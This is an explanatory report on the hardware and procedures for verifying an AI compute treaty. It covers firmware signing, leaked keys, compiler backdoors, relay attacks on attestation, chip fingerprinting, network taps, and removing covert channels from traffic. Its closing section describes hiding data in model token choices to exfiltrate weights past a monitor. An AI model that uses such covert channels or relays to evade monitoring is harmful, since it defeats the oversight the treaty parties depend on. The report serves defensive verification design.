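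Two chips inside one device still need an enclosure that neither side can open and a mechanism to compare their outputs. The blocs could build the enclosures for each other's AI chips, since each would then want the enclosures it built to be as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie reject the same exchange for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there might let one bloc restrict how the other used its chips.

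Cankaya, who works at MIRI, proposes a design without mutually trusted chips. Each side trusts only digital chips that its own country made and assembled, even if inspectors have examined the others. Each side likewise trusts only its own software or software mathematically proven to do what it should. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple analog components, such as optical splitters, which inspectors from either country can take apart and understand. Each side's chips repeat the important calculations, so a false answer from one of them shows up as a disagreement.

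This removes most of the rows in the table. China would no longer depend on Nvidia's certificates, because a Chinese chip would compute the hashes that China relies on. The arrangement also suits servers that are already running. The system is still mostly a design, but Cankaya's targets are for it to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and to take weeks or months to install.

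This approach requires someone to watch the devices for as long as they operate, because Cankaya does not expect seals or tamper-resistant enclosures alone to stop a capable state. Each party also needs a domestic source of chips, which most countries lack. Devices outside the AI chip still give only indirect evidence of what happened inside it.

Nuclear arms control illustrates how hard it is to build electronics that both sides trust. Between 1996 and 2002, experts from the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing secret details, but no state ever put them into service. The physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser later built a radiation detector around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The chip's designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for warhead inspections decades later,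 and its circuits are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope.

For a treaty between China and the United States in the next few years, Cankaya's approach is the better foundation because it doesn't require a jointly supervised factory and gives both sides the same assurance. Vendor attestation is still worth collecting because it takes little effort and forces a cheater to obtain keys, but neither side should treat a valid report as sufficient proof. Work on a shared chip should start at the same time, in case devices outside the chip prove too imprecise for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

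Either approach can borrow from the 6502. A chip that only compares hashes can be slow, so unlike an AI chip, it doesn't need the finest process available. The parties could make it with an older process and a cell library that leaves out known lookalike cells.

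## Controlling who can sign and change the firmware

A chip that left the factory as designed can still send false reports if someone changes its firmware. Most devices accept any update signed with the right key, so whoever holds that key can make them report anything. At the example site, new firmware in the power meters could subtract 10 MW from every reading and hide 10,000 chips. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts FLOP and network traffic, but these counters are accessible through firmware, and Nvidia designed them for debugging. Firmware would also enforce some treaty limits, and anyone able to sign an update could remove them. Scher and Thiergart, for example, mention a firmware restriction that would stop more than 16 chips from training a model together.

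Attestation may not expose such a change. If the firmware itself computes the hashes in the report, a malicious version can report the hashes of the approved version. A better design has code that nobody can alter take the first measurement, so that new firmware always produces a new hash. But a manufacturer that also publishes the list of approved hashes, as Nvidia does, can add the new hash to the list.

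### Secure boot and rollback protection

Secure boot stops a device from starting with unapproved firmware. It relies on a hash of a public key, which the factory burns into the device's fuses. When the device starts, code in read-only memory checks the public key against this hash, then uses the key to check the signature on the first piece of firmware. That firmware then checks the next piece.

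Signature checks alone don't block old versions, because their signatures stay valid. Suppose version 7 of a network tap's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner delete records. The developers fix it in version 8, but the Prover could reinstall version 7. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up, often built from a row of fuses. Once version 8 has moved the counter to 8, the device rejects any earlier version.

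The counter has no effect on a device that never installs version 8. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) points out that such a device could keep running a flawed release indefinitely. It suggests raising the counter in the factory and asking owners to raise it when they install new firmware, but a Prover that wanted to exploit the flaw would ignore the request. The Verifier would have to demand a version report from every registered device and treat old versions as a violation after an agreed date.

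Neither mechanism protects against flaws that nobody has reported, or against a signer who approves malicious firmware.

### When companies lost control of their keys

Companies have lost signing keys through carelessness and to ordinary criminals. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates along with their private keys. The certificates were for Windows software, not AI chip firmware. Both had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Microsoft advised administrators to restrict which Nvidia drivers their machines would load.

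In spring 2023 extortionists leaked data stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker. The data included firmware signing keys for 57 products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is a form of secure boot, and vendors cannot easily replace a leaked key because its hash is stored in the hardware's fuses. Two years later, the security company Binarly (2025) was still finding devices affected by leaked Boot Guard keys.

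Binarly disclosed another failure, PKfail, in July 2024. Secure Boot on PCs depends on a master key called the platform key. As Binarly's *PKfail* explains, firmware suppliers generated test platform keys and shared them among several manufacturers, which often failed to replace them before shipping. Some of the keys were labeled "DO NOT TRUST". Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) counts 813 products with these keys. Someone had posted the private half of one key on GitHub in December 2022, which compromised Secure Boot on more than 200 models from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel and Supermicro, according to Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024). Unlike the Boot Guard hash, a platform key can be replaced by a firmware update, and some vendors released such updates.

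A treaty device should therefore leave the factory with several spare keys in its fuses and a way to cancel a stolen one. Otherwise, one leaked key could force the parties to replace every device.

### Releasing firmware that both sides can check

Suppose the United States, China and the joint technical body that keeps the chip register are the three signers. A release could go through these steps:

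1. The developers publish the source code, the compiler and the exact build settings.
2. Each signer reviews the source and builds the firmware on its own computers.
3. The signers compare the three resulting files, called binaries, bit by bit. Any difference stops the release.
4. Each signer signs the hash of the binary with its own key.
5. They enter the hash, the version number and the signatures in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
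6. The device checks the signatures, its version counter and a proof that the release is in the log. It refuses the update if any check fails.

The comparison works only if builds are reproducible, meaning the same source, tools and settings always produce an identical binary. Otherwise, the signers cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from a harmless timestamp or a backdoor.

Reproducible builds are still rare, even in software that relies on attestation. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 applications for trusted execution environments and could not reproduce 91 per cent of them. Of the 115, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference to compare a build with, or both. The researchers reproduced seven of the other 27 from public instructions and three more with the developers' help.

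The obstacles were often small. A Microsoft framework matched only after the researchers used the same folder path as Microsoft's build server. Another project gave instructions for one version of Linux but had built its official release on a different one. Two programs generated a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match. A treaty device can avoid that last problem by keeping certificates, keys and signatures out of the part of the firmware that the signers compare.

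Low demand seems to explain the poor results better than technical difficulty. Ten of the 12 developers interviewed did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. Among commercial projects, three of the seven that used build tools designed for reproducibility were reproducible, compared with about 5 per cent of those that specified no build system. A dedicated team writing a small amount of firmware should do much better, although *Kettle* (2026) warns that a single component that doesn't build reproducibly breaks the guarantee.

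*Kettle* proposes attested builds as an alternative. In an earlier version that Wilde and colleagues describe, a trusted execution environment checks the inputs, builds the software and signs the hash of the result. This is easier for developers than rebuilding the firmware separately. But two rival states would again have to rely on a chipmaker's keys, including the kind that TEE.fail extracted, so rebuilding separately is worth the extra work.

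Someone also has to rebuild the firmware to check it. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that the Chromium browser and some other widely used programs are already reproducible, yet very few independent verifiers check them. Checking would be more likely under a treaty, because each side has a strong reason to check the other's work.

### A backdoor in the compiler

Three identical binaries could still contain the same backdoor if all the signers used the same corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into a binary). Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He altered a compiler to detect the program that checks passwords and add a backdoor to it. The compiler would also detect its own source code and add both alterations to any new compiler it built. Thompson could then delete the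 malicious lines from the source, so that anyone reading it would find nothing wrong, and every compiler built with the corrupted one would still pass on the attack.

David A. Wheeler published a test for this in 2005, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the signers want to check compiler A, which its developers built from its own source code using A itself. They need a second compiler, T, from an unrelated origin:

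1. They compile A's source with T to get a new compiler, X. Its bytes differ from A's because T generates different machine code, but X should behave exactly as the source specifies.
2. They compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. They compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean and its builds are reproducible, the two match. If A carries Thompson's attack, Y will lack it and the comparison will fail, unless T contains the same attack. T can be old and slow, since the signers use it only once per check. The United States and China should each choose a T privately and run the test on their own machines, so nobody can prepare a matching attack. The test shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for deliberate flaws.

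### How many signatures to require

Requiring more signatures makes it harder to insert a backdoor but easier to block a fix. Suppose each signer has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing its key to the same thief, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign an urgent fix in time. These figures are illustrative, and the table treats the signers as independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that the thief can sign a release within a year | Chance that an urgent fix fails |
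|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 27% |

A two-of-three signing rule would be the best compromise for three companies worried about hackers, but rival states are not independent in the way those companies are. The United States could install firmware that China had rejected by winning over the technical body, and China could do the same. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, although they note that new rules take longer to agree when more parties must approve them.

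Requiring all three signatures is therefore the better rule for new code. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second of the FlexHEG reports, would allow different thresholds for different updates. Two signatures might be enough to change a setting within a range that all three signers had already approved. Changing the list of signers should require all three, because otherwise two of them could remove the third.

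The log adds protection against stolen keys and secret deals, because even a thief with all three keys would have to publish a malicious release in the log before any device would accept it. The log combines the hashes of all releases in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change the root. With 1,000 releases, a device needs only about ten hashes to confirm that the log includes a particular release. The update can include these hashes, so the device needs no internet connection.

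Whoever runs the log could still show one version to the devices and another to the public. Several independent operators should therefore sign each root, and devices should require signatures from a majority of them. If devices required all the signatures, any one operator could block a release.

### What outsiders can check in Apple's system

Since 2024, Apple has run a system of this kind, called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company records the hashes of all the software on its servers in an append-only log. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers that attest to running software in that log can read it.

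According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can check that the log is consistent, download the binaries and run a release in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks. In June 2026 it announced that the system would expand to Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all binaries for those servers too, and to base the attestation of the most sensitive components on at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google have also developed an open-source version of the software that hosts the system.

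Apple has released source code for only some components. Outsiders can study the binaries for backdoors, but this is much slower than reading source code. The flyingpenguin blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* criticises the lack of reproducible builds, without which outsiders cannot confirm that the published source produced the software on the servers.

Apple alone approves the software and may publish a binary up to 90 days after logging it, both of which would also be unacceptable in a treaty. In 90 days, the example site could finish three runs of 10^26 FLOP. Treaty devices should refuse a release until every signer has had the source and binary for an agreed period.

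### Who may fix an urgent flaw

Suppose the owner of a tap is found to be able to delete its records, and the firmware needs a patch. If all three signers must approve it, a state already exploiting the flaw can delay it by asking for more time to review the code. If one signer can issue a patch alone, it can present a backdoor as an emergency fix. Making single-signer patches expire after a few days would help little, because a thief can send a model over a fast fibre link in seconds.

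The best solution is to separate the power to report a problem from the power to change code. Any signer could issue an order marking a device's reports as unreliable, but the order could not install code. Inspectors and other monitoring devices would take over the device's role until all three signers had approved a patch. The AI chips should keep running in the meantime, because otherwise a rival could shut down the site by falsely reporting a flaw. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

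This works well with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, because the Verifier can assume the worst about a gap of a few days. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the site would need a spare monitoring device with separately written firmware, ready to take over immediately.

A Prover might also refuse to install a patch that everyone has approved. Aarne and Petrie would give each version a limited lifetime, such as three months, after which the device locks unless it has received an update. But any signer could then threaten to refuse to sign the next version, which would eventually lock all the devices. A state that had found a way around the locks on its own chips could gain a large advantage by refusing to sign.

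Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some of the signers, perhaps a majority, extend the life of the current version. If too few signatures were needed, a state could publicly approve stricter firmware while secretly extending the old version for its own data centres. Requiring devices to accept only extensions recorded in the public log would expose this. They also suggest keeping each signing key inside a device that will not approve two conflicting versions.

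Another option is to let a device with expired firmware fall back on a permanent, restrictive version. Its owner could then keep running small jobs during a dispute. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that nobody could fix a flaw in that version without the users' cooperation.

### Devices that nobody can update

A fixed-function device has its program built into its circuits or read-only memory, so it has no signing key to steal and no updates to block. The parties review the design once, though they still have to confirm that the chip matches it. Fixed-function devices suit simple, stable jobs such as hashing the traffic in a network tap or comparing the outputs of two processors.

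The drawback is that every repair means replacing hardware. If the example site had one device in each of its 12,500 eight-chip servers and each replacement took 20 minutes, 20 technicians working eight hours a day would need 26 days. Replacing a dozen taps at the site's boundary would take one technician half a day. A new type of network link could also make even flawless devices obsolete.

Fixed-function devices are therefore the better choice at the boundary, where there are few devices and the task is simple. A guarantee processor has to keep up with new chips and training methods, so it needs updates, which all three signers should approve. The AI chips themselves will probably keep running firmware that only the manufacturer can sign, so other devices will still need to corroborate their reports.

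## Tying an attestation to the machine in the room

An attestation can mislead an inspector even if the chip's keys are safe and every signer has approved its firmware. The attestation proves that a genuine chip with the right settings exists somewhere and has just responded to a challenge, but not that this chip is the one in front of the inspector.

### How one machine can answer for another

Suppose an inspector at the example site connects a laptop to a server and sends a challenge, a fresh random number that the chip must include in its signed report. The number prevents the Prover from replaying an old report. But this server runs forbidden firmware, so it forwards the challenge to a compliant server in another building, which signs a genuine report. The first server passes that report back, and the inspector approves the first server based on the second server's report.

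Security researchers call this a relay attack. *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes a version called the cuckoo attack, in which malware on a user's computer forwards questions meant for the computer's security chip to a similar chip that the attacker owns. The manufacturer's certificate doesn't expose the swap, because it confirms only that the answer came from some genuine chip.

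A relay can also hide a missing chip. The Prover could move a registered H100 to a secret building, leave a decoy in its place and forward every challenge to the H100. The report would then show the right identity and firmware.

Parno points out that cutting the network connection isn't enough, because an attacker who has extracted a key from one chip can copy it onto the machine under inspection, which can then forge the answers by itself. He traces the problem to the assumption that the user can trust a computer's report of which security chip it contains. The inspector therefore needs evidence that doesn't depend on software the Prover controls.

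### Timing the reply

No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ v × (T − p) ÷ 2

T is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, p is the shortest time in which the chip could compute the reply, and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of travel time allows the chip to be up to about 100 km away.

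| Travel time, there and back | Greatest distance through fibre | About the size of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | A city and its surroundings |
| 10 microseconds | 1 km | A large campus |
| 1 microsecond | 100 m | A building |
| 20 nanoseconds | 2 m | A rack |

Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a Verifier facing a state should increase these distances by half. The Prover can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. A slow reply could come from a chip that is either near or far away.

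It is hard to tell from a chip's response time whether the chip is nearby, because signing an answer takes much longer than sending it. Parno reported that the security chips of the time took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the Earth about four times. The Verifier could subtract the usual half second, but a Prover that signed 1 per cent faster would gain 5 milliseconds, enough to hide that the chip was 500 km away.

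Distance-bounding protocols, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993, keep the slow signature out of the timed part:

1. The chip chooses 40 secret random bits and sends the Verifier a commitment to them.
2. The Verifier sends one random bit. The chip compares it with its first secret bit and immediately answers 0 if they match or 1 if they differ. The Verifier times the answer, and they repeat this for the other 39 bits.
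3. The chip reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. It can take as long as it likes over this step.

If the real chip is too far away, a decoy in the room cannot get its answers in time. The decoy has to guess in every round and will be right about half the time, so its chance of passing all 40 rounds is about one in a trillion.

A timing test can establish that a chip is in a particular rack only if a simple circuit produces each answer within nanoseconds. If the answers went through the server's ordinary software, delays varying by a few microseconds would add hundreds of metres of uncertainty. The firmware also has to keep the secret bits inside the chip, or the Prover could send them to the decoy in advance. No protocol of this kind can detect a decoy that holds a copy of the chip's key.

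Several landmark servers at known places can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies over the internet. Each reply time limits how far the chip can be from that server, which gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all the circles. Brass and Aarne proposed using this method for AI chips in 2024, in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Satellite navigation would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls. Developers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Scher and Thiergart see some advantage in the method's low precision, since the Prover may have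 to reveal only a chip's general location.

### Checks inside the building

Parno considers a dedicated port the most secure solution. An inspector would plug a trusted device directly into the security chip, so that no software on the server could redirect the challenge. An ordinary USB port wouldn't work, because a USB device can communicate only after the server contacts it. Chipmakers and server builders would have to agree on the new port and add it to their products.

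Parno also assumed that users could vouch for the hardware of their own computers. An inspector can't vouch for the Prover's servers, and would have to open the server and trace the wires from the port to check that they lead to the chip rather than a hidden transmitter.

Among the options that companies could plausibly introduce, Parno preferred printing a hash of the security chip's public key on a label for the user to compare. The Prover could print a new label, so the Verifier should instead compare the key with the one in the chip register. The register shows which chip signed a report but not where the chip was. The register still makes large-scale cheating harder, because if the Verifier challenges all 100,000 chips at once, every answer has to come from a different chip or stolen key.

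After an inspector identifies a server's chips, a sealed enclosure can keep that identification valid between visits, as seals do for nuclear material. The inspector could take the server to a room that blocks radio signals, disconnect it from the network and challenge its chips. This rules out a relay but not a copied key. The inspector would then seal the server inside an enclosure with a known set of cables. The seal ties the chips to the enclosure but not to the room, so the site also needs a camera to detect anyone removing the whole enclosure.

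As a cruder check, the inspector could order a server's chips to alternate between hard work and idling in a random pattern while an independent meter measures the server's power draw. An eight-chip server at the example site draws about 8 kilowatts at full load, so the changes should be easy to see. Relaying the challenge to a machine elsewhere would not by itself change the meter reading, but the Prover could also make the local machine follow the pattern. The test therefore shows that a machine of roughly the right size is present, but not which one it is. It would also force a secret job on that machine to pause whenever the pattern called for idling.

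### Recognising a chip by its flaws

Factories cannot make two chips exactly alike, and software can measure some of the differences. These differences could serve as a physical fingerprint that identifies a chip without relying on a key that someone might copy.

In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) developed a fingerprint for customers who rent a graphics processor (GPU) and suspect that the provider has substituted a different one. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to fetch data from different parts of the memory. The delays form a map that depends on the chip's internal layout. The program reduces this map to a short summary and hashes it together with evidence about the machine's location, so that a verifier can check the result without a GPU.

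The map barely changed during six hours at full load on an Nvidia RTX 5090. The delay for a typical processing unit varied by only 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025 per cent of the average. Alpay and Alpay then compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a different product with a different number of units. Their software matched all 358 processing units to the correct GPU, but this is only weak evidence that it could tell one H100 from another. For chips of the same model, they rely on earlier research.

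The researchers also located a rented B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. They discarded the result from one of the 169 devices that responded because its delay was impossibly short. Results from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The closest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the machine could be at most 79 km from it. In another test, which used 30 landmarks (measuring devices at known locations), the tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and the test could not distinguish a claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. Locating a machine precisely therefore depends on having an honest landmark nearby.

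None of these experiments included a determined cheat. Alpay and Alpay argue that a relay would fail because a GPU elsewhere would produce a different map. But the RIPE Atlas devices timed an ordinary network connection, so a server at the claimed site could answer them without using its GPU while a GPU in another country ran the fingerprint program. The provider might also record the GPU's map and replay it after moving the chip. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method is not tamper-proof and recommend vendor attestation where it is available.

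Tee and Happel (2026) designed the method in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to prevent replay and tested it on 24 Nvidia H200s. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. A random seed changes the conditions of the race. Before a chip goes on sale, the Verifier records the chip's results for many seeds, then uses each seed only once in later checks.

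A single run identified the right H200 98.8 per cent of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100 per cent. The sample was too small to show that the method would work at a large site. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the two-run result extends down to 98.5 per cent, and at that rate each check of the example site would misidentify 1,500 chips. Tee and Happel used eight recorded runs per seed, at 2.9 seconds each, so registering one chip for daily checks over five years would take almost 12 hours.

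The long running time is also a problem for verifying location. If the Prover overclocked a chip to finish 1 per cent sooner, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km away, which is farther than Kuala Lumpur is from Guangzhou. Tee and Happel themselves warn about overclocking and about a Prover that learns to simulate the chip. They have not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives transport, ageing and temperature changes, and they call for several rounds of attacks by outside testers before anyone relies on it.

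Another kind of fingerprint identifies only the type of GPU. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one that uses small rounding differences between GPU types to scramble a block of data that fills the GPU's memory. This should make it harder to hand the task to a different kind of processor, but a relay to another GPU of the same type would still pass.

### Location checks on the market and in Congress

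In *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared location methods for export controls on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. They favour a central system that pings the chips, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They consider pings more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail chips in for inspection. They expect such a system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" to run, but warn that its serious shortcomings have received too little attention.

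CSET recommends that one organisation track where each chip should be, even after several resales. A third party certified by the US Commerce Department would run the landmark servers. China would have little reason to accept that arrangement in a treaty, because a dishonest operator can report a false delay and make a distant chip look close. Each side would need its own landmarks in the other's territory, perhaps at embassies and consulates.

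Nvidia already has a product called Fleet Intelligence that estimates location. It was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, and Converge Digest (2026) reported its general release in May 2026. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. By then, it covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

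Nvidia describes a program on each server that sends readings to the company, along with a signed attestation daily or on request. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, the system judges location from server data and communication delays. PC Guide, citing Reuters, compares its accuracy to that of an IP address lookup. The example site's H100s could run the monitoring software but not the attestation, which needs one of Nvidia's two newer chip generations. The owner also controls the server the software runs on, so the software is better suited to catching smugglers than to exposing a state that can build a relay.

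The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the text that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement and let it accept either pings or "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived.

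The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would also allow company attestations, which are statements by companies rather than reports signed by chips. If the Commerce Department accepted these statements alone, the law would add little to self-reporting.

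### What each method binds

A hidden building could be across the street from the declared one, so a treaty needs much more precise evidence of location than export controls do.

| Method | What it ties the report to | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Pings from distant landmarks | A country or continent | A dishonest landmark, or a server that answers for the chip |
| Pings from nearby landmarks | A city or region | The same |
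| Timing device on site, accurate to a microsecond | A building | A copied key, or faster processing than the Verifier assumed |
| Distance bounding, accurate to tens of nanoseconds | A rack | A copied key or leaked secret bits |
| Dedicated port and cable | The chip at the end of the cable | Hidden wiring or a copied key |
| Register of keys | A particular chip, wherever it is | A relay or a copied key |
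| Physical fingerprint | A particular chip, wherever it is | A relay or a good simulation |
| Sealed enclosure and camera | The chips that inspectors identified earlier, in the same room | A defeated seal or a mistake in the first identification |
| Random power pattern | Some machine on the metered cable | A local machine that follows the pattern |

For the H100s already at the example site, the most practical combination is a register of keys, a first identification in a shielded room, and seals and cameras from then on. Testing all 12,500 servers this way would take a long time, so inspectors could start with a random sample and seal those servers as they go. If the parties design a new security chip together, they should give it a dedicated port and a distance-bounding circuit. An inspector could then identify a chip in its rack without disconnecting the server or moving it to another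 room.

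## Checking declared work from outside the chip

Several designs from 2026 treat the chips as untrusted machines in a closed room and don't use the chips' own reports. These designs record everything that enters and leaves the room, and later check whether the declared work explains it.

The most detailed of these is Cankaya's reference architecture, a working paper published in June 2026. It groups chips that serve customers into pods of a few hundred, and all traffic in or out of a pod passes through a network tap. With 400 chips per pod, the example site would have 250 pods. The taps record continuously, but nobody examines the traffic until the Verifier picks a random sample, so the site needs many simple recorders and only a few powerful computers.

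### One request, from the tap to the verdict

Suppose a customer sends a contract to the example site on 3 March and asks a declared model to translate it.

1. The contract enters a pod, and the translation comes out as a stream of tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. The tap hashes this traffic in groups of packets, without knowing where the contract begins or ends. It runs no software that an attacker could alter.
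2. The tap sends the hashes down an optical fibre that a splitter divides, so both sides receive them. Each side notes the time of arrival. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
3. The Prover keeps the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic, and computes the hashes again to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. It also writes a manifest stating which job each group of hashes belongs to.
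4. In June the Verifier picks some hashes at random, including one from the translation. It sends this challenge over a one-way link to an auditing environment inside the Prover's site.
5. The Prover supplies the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the settings needed to repeat the job.
6. The auditing environment contains at least three computer systems with different hardware, software and suppliers. The Prover trusts one, the Verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each system checks the hashes, runs the declared model on the contract and compares the result with the recorded translation. It then checks whether the job obeyed the rules.
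7. The systems compare verdicts. If they agree, a short result leaves the environment. For a compliant job, it could simply list the hashes that passed.

If the Prover can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge. If the translation comes out differently, the Prover may have lied about the job or its settings, but a technical fault could also cause the difference. If the three systems disagree, no verdict is released and the two sides investigate.

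Storing the plaintext is cheap relative to the cost of the site. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. The estimate assumes a wasteful format that adds 200 bytes to every token, so the real figure should be much lower.

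The parties have to choose the size of each hashed group carefully. If a hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and read the customer's text by looking for matches. Hashing 100 packets together makes this guessing infeasible.

### Letting each side watch the other's devices

The Verifier relies on taps and computers that handle the Prover's secrets, so the Prover needs to see everything these devices send out. An optical splitter makes this possible. In the simplest kind, the glass cores of two fibres are fused, so light from one passes into both. An inspector can examine the join under a microscope.

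A splitter gives the Prover a copy of the message, but a malicious device could also hide information in the timing of its pulses or in small changes to the light. To remove these hidden signals, the Prover adds a relay that converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the message on in batches or at random times. The relay could itself change the message, so a second splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the Verifier's device for comparison.

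Challenges travel into the auditing environment over a one-way link called a data diode, which has only a laser at the sending end and only a receiver at the other. The Prover can also monitor the fibre for any light travelling backwards.

The Verifier's computer could still leak information through deliberate faults. For example, it could give a wrong verdict whenever it finds a particular word in the Prover's records. The resulting disagreement would block the release, and the Verifier would learn from this that the word was there. Each fault reveals one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

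The Verifier controls programmable machines in the auditing environment that read model weights and customer data, so even a few leaked bits could matter. The environment may need only three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. Putting an environment at every site keeps confidential data from leaving, even in encrypted form, but creates more places to guard. Sharing one environment between sites would leave fewer places to guard, but encrypted confidential data would have to leave the sites.

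Each side also needs fast AI chips to repeat the work, and it may not trust any of the available ones. Cankaya proposes having a small trusted computer give the fast chip the inputs but not the Prover's recorded output. The small computer then compares the chip's result with that output. A compromised chip cannot copy an answer it has never received, so it has to do the calculation correctly to pass.

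### Removing hidden messages from the traffic

A cheating Prover could send a secret out in ordinary traffic without changing the readable content. Every packet has a header with fields such as a port number, which computers use to keep track of their connections. A data centre opening a connection can usually choose from about 28,000 ports, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits of hidden information. At 1,000 new connections per second, that is about 160 megabytes a day.

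Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to remove such messages at the site's boundary. The device sits behind the point where incoming traffic is decrypted and rewrites the header fields of every packet that passes. It keeps a table of the original values so that replies still reach the right computer.

The new values must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess some of them might hijack a connection. But if either party chose them, it could use them to send messages of its own. The two parties therefore generate the numbers together:

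1. Each party's device picks a random number and sends the other a commitment to it.
2. Both devices reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit. The result has a 0 where the two bits match and a 1 where they differ.

Neither party can steer the result, because each has to commit before seeing the other's number. The devices prepare long lists of numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait, and the gateway must use them in order. Both parties check this by watching the gateway's output through splitters.

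The gateway then buffers packets and releases them on a fixed schedule to limit signalling through timing. A Prover could still signal by varying how many packets it sends in each 10-millisecond window, or the order in which packets from different connections leave. Cankaya and colleagues would fix the number of packets per connection and give the connections a set order. The Prover could then signal through timing only by opening or closing connections.

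The gateway's separate parts have good precedents. Stock exchanges already use taps with precise clocks, and researchers have built a device that cleans headers on a 100-gigabit link. But nobody has tested the complete gateway in hardware, and Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation ran at only 39 megabits per second.

### Why an almost identical answer isn't enough

Once the headers are cleaned, the model's answers are the best remaining place to hide a message. A model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, so a Prover could write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker who controls a server could smuggle out a model's weights this way.

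Re-execution removes most of this freedom if the Prover must declare the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from Rinberg's results that about 0.1 bits per token would remain, because the comparison must tolerate small numerical differences. The table applies their assumptions to the example site, with every chip producing 2,000 tokens per second.

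| Hiding place | Hidden data | Time to send a 200-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers nobody checks (theoretical maximum) | 3.4 gigabits per second | 8 minutes |
| Answers checked with a small tolerance | 20 megabits per second | 22 hours |
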